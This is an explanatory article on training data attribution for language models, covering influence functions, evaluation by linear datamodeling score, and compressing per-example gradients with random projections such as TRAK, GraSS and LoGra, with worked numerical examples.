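# Logging compressed gradients during training for later influence analysis

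## What is a per-example gradient, and why keep a record of it?

Training data attribution studies which training examples made a machine-learning model behave as it does. An attribution method scores every training example by how much it contributed to a given behaviour, such as a wrong answer or an odd turn of phrase. Many of the methods that scale to large language models compute these scores from per-example gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's parameters. Each gradient contains one number for every parameter, and a training run produces billions of gradients. Researchers have therefore developed shorter substitutes that developers can save during training or soon after, then search later to trace a behaviour to the examples behind it.

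### One step of training

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it receives a passage of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures the error in these predictions, and is low when the tokens that actually came next had high probability. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient makes the passage more probable. A per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on a single training example.

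Training code handles many examples at once, in a batch. For stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, write one step as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), with the sum running over the examples z in batch Bₜ.

Here θₜ stands for all the parameters at step t, and ∇ℓ(θₜ, z) is the per-example gradient of z. The learning rate ηₜ is a small number that sets how far the parameters move. Some code averages over the batch instead of summing, as in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026), which changes the result only by a constant factor. A checkpoint is a saved copy of θ at some step.

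For a sense of scale, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of an open 8-billion-parameter model in unusual detail. Training used 15 trillion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words). Each batch held 1,024 sequences for the first 8 trillion tokens and 2,048 after that. The run took 2.6 million steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00011, and the team released intermediate checkpoints and the final model.

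An early step of that run summed the gradients of 1,024 sequences into one list of 8 billion numbers, the same length as the gradient of a single sequence. The individual gradients can't be recovered from the sum. Suppose a model has two parameters and a batch holds two examples, with gradients (2, −1) and (−2, 3). The sum is (0, 2), so the first parameter doesn't change, although each example alone would have changed it. A batch with gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1) would have given exactly the same update. *R&B* (2025), a paper on balancing training data across topics, notes that standard training pipelines supply only the per-batch gradient. The optimiser uses that gradient and the next step overwrites it, leaving no record of what each example contributed.

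### The influence function

The formula behind most of this field comes from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. They began with a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions differ if one training example had been missing? Retraining once per example is hopeless, so they worked out how the trained parameters shift when one example's weight in the loss rises by a tiny amount. They then extended that shift in a straight line to the point where the example has no weight at all. The resulting score for training example i and query q, a query being the model output under investigation, is

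score(i, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

The rightmost factor, g_i, is the training gradient, which describes how example i was pulling on the parameters. H is the curvature matrix (here the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss), which describes how sharply the loss bends in each parameter direction. Multiplying g_i by the inverse of H and dividing by n, the number of training examples, gives the predicted shift in the parameters if example i were removed. The query gradient g_q converts that shift into a change in the query's loss. The score divided by n is therefore the predicted rise in the query's loss without example i, so a positive score means the example helped. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they measured the effect of adding weight to an example; later papers mostly drop it.

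The inverse curvature is the least intuitive factor, and Koh and Liang explain it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Suppose again that there are two parameters, with curvature 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second, and that the query gradient is (1, 1). One training example has gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Both have an inner product of 1 with the query gradient, but the influence function gives 0.25 for the first example and 2 for the second. Moving the first parameter sharply raises the loss on the other examples, so removing one example barely changes that parameter. The loss rises more slowly along the second parameter, so removing one example can change it much more.

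Leaving out the inverse curvature distorts the scores. In a classifier that Koh and Liang trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the test image's label scored as helpful without it, and every other image as harmful, even though many images with the same label were actually harmful. Examples that the model still predicts badly also have large training gradients, so outliers can dominate the scores.

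Koh and Liang tested the approximation on a simple linear classifier of the ten digits. They removed each of the 500 highest-scoring examples in turn and retrained, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. But their derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network satisfies neither condition. Its curvature matrix may not have an inverse, so practitioners add a small constant, called the damping, to its diagonal.

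Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took the resulting mismatch apart into five pieces:

- Retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum from the one that continued training would reach.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
- Most networks stop training early, so retraining mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of simply training for longer.
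- The straight-line extrapolation has an error of its own.
- So does the approximate inversion of the curvature matrix.

In most of the networks Bae and colleagues tested, the extrapolation and inversion errors were at least ten times smaller than the rest. The calculation was fairly sound, and the disagreement came from comparing its result with the wrong experiment. In a neural network, the score approximates how the trained model would change if one example lost its weight while the model's predictions stayed close to what they already were. They call this local adjustment the proximal Bregman response function. The score is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, but it does not approximate the effect of training a model from the beginning without the example. Much of the argument over whether influence functions "work" comes from that difference.

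### Why the query comes late

A query can be about any property of the model that can be measured as a single number. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) defines the query gradient as the gradient of that number at the trained parameters. For a question about a particular document, the number is the loss on that document. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply influence functions to language models with 810 million parameters or more. Its queries included answers given by an AI assistant, and it looked for the pretraining sequences that led the model to give such answers.

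Developers seldom know these questions in advance. While GPT-5.1 was in training, for example, nobody had any reason to write a query about goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that, from GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. No drop in test scores revealed the habit, and it took several model generations to become obvious. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced it to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions.

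Even a developer who knew every question in advance could not compute the query gradients during training, because they depend on the trained parameters, which do not exist until training ends. But as Heo and colleagues note, a training example's gradient at a fixed model does not depend on the query, so one saved copy can be used for every later question.

### The shape of a layer's gradient

Per-example gradients have a structure that makes them much easier to handle than their length suggests. Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers, each of which multiplies an incoming vector a by a matrix of weights W. The numbers in a are the layer's input activations. After the model has made its predictions, training runs a backward pass, which works from the last layer to the first and computes for each layer a vector g, the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's outputs.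 The chain rule then gives the gradient of the weights as a sum over the T tokens of the example:

∇W = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ.

Each term is an outer product, a matrix that holds every entry of g multiplied by every entry of a.

Consider a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and an example of two tokens. The first token has activations (1, 0, 2) and output gradients (0.5, −1). Its outer product has the rows (0.5, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −2). The second token, with activations (0, 3, 1) and output gradients (1, 0.5), adds the rows (0, 3, 1) and (0, 1.5, 0.5). The example's gradient for this layer is their sum:

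| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Output 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Comparing two such gradients does not require building either matrix. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, uses the fact that the inner product of two examples' gradients equals a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each example. Each pair contributes the inner product of its activations times the inner product of its output gradients. Suppose a second example has one token, with activations (1, 1, 0) and output gradients (2, 0). Pairing it with the first token above contributes 1 × 1, and pairing it with the second contributes 3 × 2, for a total of 7. Multiplying the two full matrices entry by entry and summing the products also gives 7.

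The vectors are smaller than the matrix only for short enough sequences, though. A feed-forward layer in the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model has 4,096 inputs and 21,504 outputs, so its matrix has 88 million weights. The vectors take 25,600 numbers per token. That comes to 13 million numbers for a passage of 512 tokens, far fewer than the matrix, but 105 million for a full sequence of 4,096 tokens, which is more. The structure also makes compression less work, because one can shorten each a and each g before multiplying them.

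Individual gradients can be obtained from a single batched backward pass. The pass carries each example's output gradients separately, and the examples merge only in the final multiplication that forms ∇W. *Traceprop* (2026), which describes a tool for logging gradients during fine-tuning, reports that gradients assembled this way had a cosine similarity of 1.000000 with gradients computed one example at a time, for every example in the batch.

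### The storage bill

Saving all of these gradients would take a lot of storage. In half precision, which uses two bytes per number, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB. Heo and colleagues give figures of about 62 GB for 32-billion-parameter models and 162 MB for GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments.

A hypothetical run with the dimensions of Apertus would train on 15 trillion tokens, or about 3.7 billion sequences of 4,096 tokens. At 16 GB each, the gradients of those sequences would fill roughly 59 exabytes, or 59 million terabytes. One batch of 1,024 sequences would produce 16 terabytes, and the run would have millions of batches. At four bytes per token, a sequence takes about 16 KB to store as text, so its gradient is a million times larger than the text.

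Storing each entry at lower precision does not save enough space. Even at one bit per entry, a gradient with 8 billion entries would take 1 GB, and the whole collection would take 3.7 exabytes. The number of entries has to fall by a factor of many thousands. Nearly all of the storage is needed because the query gradient is not known from the start. If it were, a four-byte score for each sequence would be enough, and the scores would fit in 15 GB.

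### Two ways to check a score

Any compressed substitute loses something, and judging the loss takes a standard. Researchers use two, and they measure different things.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), along with an attribution method also called TRAK. The tester draws random subsets of equal size from the training data (commonly half the data each), trains a new model on each subset and records its output on the query. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, averaged over queries. It is 1 when both rank the subsets in the same order and around 0 when the predictions are no better than chance.

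In a toy case, four training examples A, B, C and D have scores 4, 2, 1 and −3, and the output rises as the model does better on the query.

| Subset | Predicted: sum of scores | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| A, D | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| C, D | −2 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

Two subsets have swapped places, and the rank correlation is 0.8.

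Park and colleagues think 100 to 500 retrained models give a usable estimate. In a typical test, *Bergson* (2026) evaluates its open-source library with 400 retrainings of GPT-2 for 50 queries. Nobody retrains a frontier model that many times, so the evidence from LDS comes from small models.

Even a perfect method would also be expected to score below 1, because models trained on the same subset differ in their random starting parameters and data order, and this noise lowers the correlation. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show that the noise divides the true ordinary (Pearson) correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance and R is the number of retrainings per subset. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier, so a perfect method would score about 0.48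 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, λ was 0.39, and a perfect method would score about 0.85 and 0.96. Published LDS figures are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same number of retrainings or have been corrected for noise. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset, which let them reproduce the usual five-retraining score with two to five times fewer training runs.

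Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the predicted effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the correlation stays the same under any increasing transformation of the predictions. A method that overstates every effect tenfold can therefore still score 1.

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out asks about one particular training run. Wang and colleagues, who take the idea from work by Hara and others in 2019, define it as follows. Let example z take part in step s of a run that ends with parameters θ_T. Repeat the run with the same starting point and the same batches in the same order, but leave z out of step s, and call the final parameters θ′_T. The quantity is the difference in the query's loss,

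ℓ(θ′_T, q) − ℓ(θ_T, q).

Trajectory-specific values depend on when an example appears in training. If the same paragraph appears early in the run and again near the end, the two copies can have widely different trajectory-specific values. The influence function gives both the same score because it uses only the final model.

Measuring how a training example affected a model requires replaying training without it. Liu and colleagues trained three models, of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on 512 short sequences in batches of 32, for a run of only 16 steps. They picked 50 sequences at random, replayed the run once without each of them, and recorded how the loss changed on 64 held-out sequences. For each held-out sequence, they computed the Spearman correlation between the attribution scores and the 50 measured changes, then averaged these correlations. They used full 32-bit precision and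 turned off dropout, a common source of randomness in training, because dropping one sequence changes the loss too little to detect otherwise.

The choice between the two depends on the question. LDS averages over many possible training runs, so it suits questions about how a dataset tends to affect models. Someone investigating a deployed model cares about the one run that produced it. *MAGIC* (2025) argues that predicting a single model is harder than predicting the average, because perfect predictions for individual models could be averaged over random seeds to predict the average perfectly, while a perfect prediction of the average may still be wrong about any given model.

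### What to save instead

The influence formula uses a training gradient only through its inner product with another vector. The full gradient can therefore be replaced by a gradient sketch, a short vector built so that inner products between sketches approximate those between the full gradients. Heo and colleagues tested sketches of less than 16 KB per example. At 16 KB per sequence, the gradient store for the hypothetical run would take 59 terabytes instead of 59 exabytes. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes answering a query as a search for similar vectors, a task for which fast software already exists.

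For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curvature matrix in the middle of the formula has 64 billion billion entries. In half precision, it would take up more space than all 3.7 billion gradients together. Developers can instead save compact statistics, such as those used by EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the matrix. The size of these statistics does not grow with the number of training examples.

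A developer can instead save what is needed to recompute the gradients: checkpoints, the training data, and the order in which the model saw it. The developer can then run the data through a saved checkpoint in a post-hoc pass, or replay part of the original run. This takes modest storage and lets the developer delay choosing how to compress the gradients, but it requires more computation later. Choe and colleagues estimate that recomputing every training gradient takes about as much computation as one full pass of training, which often costs more than $1 million for a large language model. A developer who keeps no sketches must repeat that computation for each new round of queries.

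## How does a random projection shrink a gradient without losing the comparison?

The simplest way to sketch a gradient is with a random projection. A developer fills a matrix P with random numbers. P has one column for each of the model's p parameters but only k rows, where k is typically a few thousand. Multiplying P by a gradient g gives the sketch Pg, a list of k numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of all the gradient's entries. The weights don't depend on the training data or the queries, so the developer can choose them before training starts.

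The short gradients (3, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 2, 2) have an inner product of 7. A projection matrix with one row of random signs, (+1, −1, +1, +1), turns the first into 3 − 1 + 0 + 2 = 4 and the second into 1 − 0 + 2 + 2 = 5, and their product is 20. The row (+1, +1, −1, −1) gives 2 and −3, with a product of −6. Across all sixteen possible rows, the products average exactly 7. A single row gives the right answer on average but is usually far off, so a useful sketch averages over thousands of rows.

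### The size of the error

Suppose the entries of P are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The inner product of the sketches of g and h is

(Pg)ᵀ(Ph) = gᵀ(PᵀP)h.

Each diagonal entry of PᵀP is a sum of k squares, each with expected value 1/k, so its expected value is 1. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products of two independent numbers with mean 0, so its expected value is 0. The expected value of PᵀP is therefore the identity matrix, and the expression is an unbiased estimate of gᵀh.

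To find the variance, let g and h have length 1, so that their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, c. Let the entries of P follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and multiply P by √k so that they have variance 1. Each row then turns g and h into two standard normal numbers, x and y, with correlation c. Their product has mean c, and its square has mean 1 + 2c², so its variance is 1 + 2c² − c² = 1 + c². The estimate averages k independent products of this kind, which gives it a variance of

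(1 + c²)/k.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a sketch of a given length is as accurate for a model with 8 billion parameters as for a tiny one.

With k = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 1/64, or 0.016. A training example whose true cosine with the query is 0.3 is therefore more than 18 standard deviations above zero. An example with a true cosine of 0.02 is only 1.3 above, so about one unrelated example in ten will score higher than 0.02 by chance.

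If nearly all of the 3.7 billion sequences in a run the size of Apertus had a cosine of zero with the query, about one in ten, or 370 million, would score above 0.02 by chance, and the highest would reach about 0.1. A sequence with a true cosine of 0.3 would still rank above them, but weakly related sequences would be mixed in with unrelated ones. Halving the noise takes four times as many numbers, so k would have to be about 96,000 for a true cosine of 0.02 to match the highest score among unrelated sequences.

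Sketches estimate totals over groups more reliably than individual scores. The sketch of a sum of gradients is the sum of their sketches, and the errors partly cancel. If 1,000 sequences each have a cosine of 0.02 with the query but otherwise point in unrelated directions, the noise in their average score is only about 0.0006. A sketch can therefore show that a website or topic mattered even when it can't rank the individual pages. Averaging helps little with near-duplicate pages, because they all receive nearly the same error. Running the query again doesn't help, because the same matrix gives the same errors.

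The projection error grows in proportion to the product of the two gradients' lengths, so an outlier with a very long gradient gets a very noisy score. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, scales every preconditioned gradient to length 1 and compares cosines.

### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss guarantee

The variance describes one comparison, but a gradient store needs billions of comparisons to be roughly accurate at once. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that this is possible. For n vectors and a chosen error ε, a suitable random matrix with on the order of (log n)/ε² rows will, with high probability, preserve the distance between every pair of vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε.

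Schioppa (2024) outlines the argument in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*. The chance that a single vector's sketched length is off by more than ε falls exponentially as k grows. To keep the error within ε for the differences between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of vectors, k therefore has to grow only in proportion to log n. Sketches for 3.7 billion training examples need to be about 60 percent longer than sketches for a million.

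The guarantee is weaker for inner products than for lengths. Since gᵀh = (‖g + h‖² − ‖g − h‖²)/4, a small percentage error in the lengths becomes a small absolute error in the inner product. An error of 0.05 hardly matters for a cosine of 0.9, but it is more than twice as large as a cosine of 0.02.

The guarantee also covers only plain inner products, but the influence function puts an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients. The curvature is usually estimated from the sketches, as a k × k matrix. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRASS* that this smaller matrix misses any curvature outside the k directions that the projection keeps. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) works out how long the sketches must be. Without damping, they preserve every score exactly only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which is the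 number of independent directions in which the loss curves. For a large language model, that number could be in the billions. With damping, the required k depends on the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions whose curvature exceeds the damping. Heavier damping permits shorter sketches, but it also changes what the score measures.

### From influence sketching to TRAK

Random projection was first used in influence analysis with simple regression models. In *Influence Sketching*, Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) looked for the files, out of 2.3 million program files, that had most affected a malware classifier. They used Cook's distance, a 1977 measure of how far a regression's fitted weights move when one example is left out. Each file had 98,450 features, so Cook's distance would have required inverting a matrix with that many rows and columns. They instead projected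 each file's features down to 5,000 numbers and inverted the smaller matrix.

Deleting the highest-scoring tenth of the training files cut the classifier's accuracy on new files from 99.47 to 90.24 percent, while deleting a random tenth cut it only to 99.45 percent. Wojnowicz and colleagues repeated the calculation with another, independent random matrix, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9995. We shouldn't expect sketches to answer queries that consistently, because Cook's distance in effect compares each example with itself, where the signal is strongest, and multiplies the result by a prediction error that the projection does not change.

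Park and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks with TRAK, which has five steps:

1. Treat the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. For a classifier, the output is the log-odds of the correct answer, and training then resembles a logistic regression in which each example's features are its gradient.
2. Project the gradients with a random Gaussian matrix. Most of their experiments used between 4,000 and 20,000 rows.
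3. Score each training example with a standard formula for removing one example from a logistic regression: φ_qᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Here φ_q and φᵢ are the sketches of the query and of example i, the rows of Φ are all the training sketches, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for example i.
4. Repeat this with several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
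5. Shrink the scores towards zero, so that the smallest become exactly zero.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ stands in for the curvature. Leaving it out lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056 for a classifier of cats and dogs, a far bigger drop than Park and colleagues got from any other change they tried in that experiment. On a question-answering task with BERT, an early language model, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.416 in 640 minutes on one GPU, using ten trained models. An older influence-function method reached 0.114 in 18,000 minutes. Estimating the scores directly from 20,000 retrained models reached 0.344 in 176,000 minutes.

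Much of TRAK's accuracy comes from averaging over models. The LDS was 0.096 with one cats-and-dogs model and about 0.5 with 100. Several checkpoints from one run can partly replace separate runs. On a ten-class image task, 100 checkpoints from 100 runs gave an LDS of 0.355, and 100 checkpoints from only five runs gave 0.329. Early checkpoints were less useful. Stopping all 100 models after one pass through the data gave 0.100, compared with 0.308 after 25 passes.

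Lengthening the sketch past a certain k lowered the LDS, and Park and colleagues suspect that a short sketch prevents some overfitting in the third step. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training examples. In this setting, the linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. The projection can add significant further error, and with too few projections TRAK may fail to find the influential examples reliably.

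Nobody trains ten copies of a frontier language model just to attribute its outputs, and later methods for large models have mostly kept the projection and dropped the averaging across copies. Liu and colleagues survey some of these methods, including LoGra, which projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, and TrackStar, which attributes behaviour to pretraining data. Other methods, including EK-FAC, focus on approximating the curvature. Hu and colleagues still use TRAK on smaller models, with ten checkpoints, to test new kinds of projection.

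### Cheaper matrices

A dense matrix, in which every entry is a Gaussian number or a random sign, takes a lot of computation to apply. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a dense projection takes two per parameter for each row. With 4,096 rows and sequences of 4,096 tokens, projecting every sequence's gradient would add about a third to the computation of training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the matrix would also fill 66 terabytes in half precision. Park and colleagues avoid storing it by generating the entries on the GPU as needed, but this doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

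Most entries in the projection matrix can be zero. *Traceprop* describes a matrix in which each entry is zero with probability 2/3 and otherwise √(3/k) or −√(3/k). The sparsest useful version has one nonzero entry per column, so each number in the gradient gets a random sign and is added to one randomly chosen slot of the sketch. This takes p additions regardless of the sketch's length, and zeros in the gradient can be skipped. For any single comparison, the variance is exactly the same as with a dense matrix of random signs. The errors are less even, though, because a comparison can go badly wrong if two of the gradient's largest entries land in the same slot, whereas a dense matrix spreads every entry over all k slots.

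Hadamard-based maps reduce this risk by mixing the gradient first. A Hadamard matrix contains only +1s and −1s, up to a scaling factor, arranged so that a fast algorithm can multiply by it in about p log p steps. After random sign flips, this multiplication spreads a gradient concentrated in a few entries almost evenly across all entries. A very sparse matrix can then shrink the mixed gradient.

Schioppa found that these older designs run slowly on modern chips. Sketching one GPT-2 gradient with FJL, the standard Hadamard-based map, took 9 seconds on a TPU (Google's AI chip) because FJL fetches entries from scattered places in memory. Schioppa designed three replacements. AFJL flips signs, applies a shuffled Hadamard matrix, multiplies each entry by a Gaussian number and keeps the first k results. AFFD adds a second shuffled Hadamard matrix before keeping only k results. QK uses a random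 orthogonal matrix assembled from small ones. The last two columns below give the shortest sketch whose inner products correlated with the true ones at above 0.95 or 0.99.

| Map | GPU time (ms) | TPU time (ms) | k for 0.95 | k for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FJL | 123 | 8,997 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Fastfood | 197 | 8,694 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| AFFD | 205 | 134 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| AFJL | 116 | 89 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
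| QK | 82 | 64 | 16,384 | 131,072 |

QK is the fastest, but it needs sketches 16 times as long as AFFD's, which makes it a poor choice for a store that holds one sketch per training example. AFFD's running time barely changes with k. At k = 262,144, it took 0.21 seconds on a GPU, while the dense projection from TRAK took 15.5 seconds. The correlations are a weak test, because a few large inner products can produce a high correlation even when the small ones are in the wrong order.

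Fastfood, an earlier design that researchers had borrowed for sketching gradients, splits the gradient into blocks, scrambles each block and adds up the results. Schioppa proved that the lengths of these sketches do not always concentrate around the true ones. In the counterexample, the gradient is zero outside one block, and the first Hadamard step turns that block into a single 1 followed by zeros. The next step multiplies the 1 by a Gaussian random number, and no later step changes the length. The sketch's length therefore depends on a single random draw, and it is less than half the true value about 38 percent of the time, whatever the value of k. Fastfood still did well on GPT-2's gradients, which Schioppa suggests may be because real gradients never take this form. But AFFD has a proof of concentration, and it matches or beats Fastfood's accuracy for the same k.

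All of these maps read the whole gradient, but GraSS, a method from Hu and colleagues, skips most of it. Many entries in a single example's gradient are zero, partly because common activation functions switch off some of the network's units, and many of the rest are redundant. GraSS first keeps only a subset of the entries, chosen either at random or by a short optimisation aimed at preserving inner products. It then shrinks the subset with the sparsest kind of projection. The amount of computation depends on the size of the subset instead of the size of the model.

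They tested GraSS inside TRAK on an image classifier with 4.8 million parameters and a music generator with 13 million. These are the results for k = 8,192, with the time spent on compression:

| Compression | Image LDS | Seconds | Music LDS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard-based | 0.475 | 81.9 | 0.401 | 269.9 |
| Sparse projection only | 0.475 | 17.5 | 0.386 | 21.3 |
| GraSS, random subset | 0.455 | 0.4 | 0.341 | 2.7 |
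| Random subset only | 0.424 | 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.5 |

GraSS kept under 1 percent of the image classifier's gradient before projecting, and about 4 percent of the music generator's. It was roughly 100 to 200 times faster than the Hadamard-based map, but lost a modest amount of accuracy for images and more for music. Keeping 8,192 random entries and skipping the projection worked tolerably for images but failed for music. On GPT-2, a random subset and sparse projection both had an LDS of 0.239 when each layer's sketch had 4,096 numbers. With 1,024 numbers per layer, the random subset had an LDS of 0.148 and sparse projection had 0.190. Hu and colleagues leave open why random subsets work as well as they do.

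FactGraSS, a variant for large models, takes its subset from each layer's inputs and output gradients, so the full gradient never has to be formed. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it compressed 73,800 tokens per second, against 26,900 for LoGra. The gain for the whole job of computing, compressing and saving the gradients was much smaller, 8,700 against 7,400, because the model's forward and backward passes take most of the time once compression is this fast.

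### Why the random seed matters

A query's gradient has to go through the same matrix as the training gradients, even if the query arrives months later. The estimate is unbiased only because PᵀP averages to the identity. If the training sketches used P and the query used an independent matrix Q, the score would be gᵀPᵀQh, which averages to zero because PᵀQ does. With k = 4,096, even a unit-length gradient compared with itself would score around 0, give or take 0.016, instead of 1. The software would return a random ranking without reporting an error.

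Final scores computed with different random matrices can still be compared, which is why the two runs by Wojnowicz and colleagues could agree so closely. TRAK also draws a new matrix for each of its models, but compares sketches only within a model.

The developer doesn't have to store the matrix, because a pseudo-random number generator can rebuild it from a seed, the short number that starts the generator. Rebuilding it also requires the type of map, the value of k, the exact generator and the order in which the code lists the parameters. In Schioppa's example code for models split across several chips, each slice of the model derives its own seed from its position, so dividing the same model into eight slices instead of four produces a different matrix. If GraSS chose its subset by optimisation, the developer must also save the list of chosen entries, because no seed will reproduce it.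 It takes little extra work to sketch a known test vector during logging and save the result, which lets anyone who rebuilds the matrix later check that it gives the same answer.

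## How do LoGra and other low-rank methods avoid building the full gradient?

Most of the projections described so far compute the full gradient before compressing it. For a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, they form 16.8 million numbers for every example and then reduce them to a few thousand. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, avoids forming the full gradient matrix by shortening the vectors whose products make up the gradient and multiplying only the short versions.

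### Projecting before multiplying

LoGra gives each linear layer two random matrices. P_in has one column for each of the layer's inputs and k_in rows, and P_out has one column for each output and k_out rows. For every token, the method takes three steps:

1. Multiply the input activations a by P_in, which leaves k_in numbers.
2. Multiply the output gradients g by P_out, which leaves k_out numbers.
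3. Form the outer product of the two short vectors and add it to a running total for the example.

The total is a small k_out × k_in matrix that serves as the example's sketch for that layer. The projection is two-sided because it shrinks the layer's inputs and output gradients separately.

The result is exactly what we would get by building the full gradient ∇W first and projecting it afterwards. Both matrices are the same for every token, so they can move outside the sum:

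Σₜ (P_out gₜ)(P_in aₜ)ᵀ = P_out (Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ) P_inᵀ = P_out ∇W P_inᵀ.

Each entry of the sketch is therefore a weighted sum of all the entries of ∇W, as in any random projection. The weight on the entry for output m and input n is one number from column m of P_out times one number from column n of P_in. If we write ∇W as a long vector, these weights form the matrix P_in ⊗ P_out, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which contains every product of an entry of the first matrix with an entry of the second. LoGra applies this huge matrix without constructing it.

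The earlier two-token example has activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) and output gradients (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.5). Suppose P_in has the single row (1, −1, 1) and P_out the single row (1, 1). The first token's activations project to 3 and its output gradient to −0.5, with a product of −1.5. The second token's project to −2 and 1.5, with a product of −3. The sketch is the sum of these products, −4.5. The full gradient has the rows (0.5, 3, 2) and (−1, 1.5, −1.5). Applying the same projections to it means flipping the sign of the middle column and adding all the entries, which also gives −4.5.

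For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a 64 × 64 projection reduces 16.8 million gradient entries to 4,096. A dense projection matrix would need 4,096 rows of 16.8 million entries, or about 69 billion in total. LoGra's two small matrices have about 524,000 entries in total. For a whole 8-billion-parameter model, Choe and colleagues put LoGra's matrices at about 1 GB, compared with many terabytes for a dense matrix.

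Avoiding the full gradient also reduces the arithmetic. Sketching takes about 528,000 multiplications per token in this layer, while the layer's own forward and backward passes take about 50 million, so in theory the sketch adds about 1 percent. The real overhead is larger, since the speeds that Hu and colleagues measured for LoGra on Llama 3.1 imply that compression took more than a quarter of the logging time.

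An appendix to *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) proposed the same projection before LoGra and proved that inner products of the projected gradients are correct on average. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used the projection in TrackStar, which searched a pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens for examples that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model.

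### The price of the structure

The estimates are unbiased because the two random matrices are independent and each preserves inner products on average. But the errors can be larger than those of a dense projection of the same size. Suppose two one-token examples have identical activations but unrelated output gradients, so the true cosine between their gradients is 0. A dense projection to 4,096 numbers estimates this cosine with a standard deviation of about 0.016. With a 64 × 64 projection, the standard deviation is about 0.13, eight times as large, because only the 64 rows of P_out can separate the two examples. If the activations are also unrelated, the two projections are equally accurate. Errors also partly cancel across layers, since each layer has its own random matrices.

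*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* finds the same weakness in its worst-case guarantees. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many numbers with a dense sketch but sixteen times as many with a two-sided sketch, because each of the two matrices has to meet the error target by itself.

Longer sketches improved LoGra's results when Hu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2. The LDS rose from 0.119 with 256 numbers per layer to 0.182 with 1,024 and 0.234 with 4,096, while compression time barely changed.

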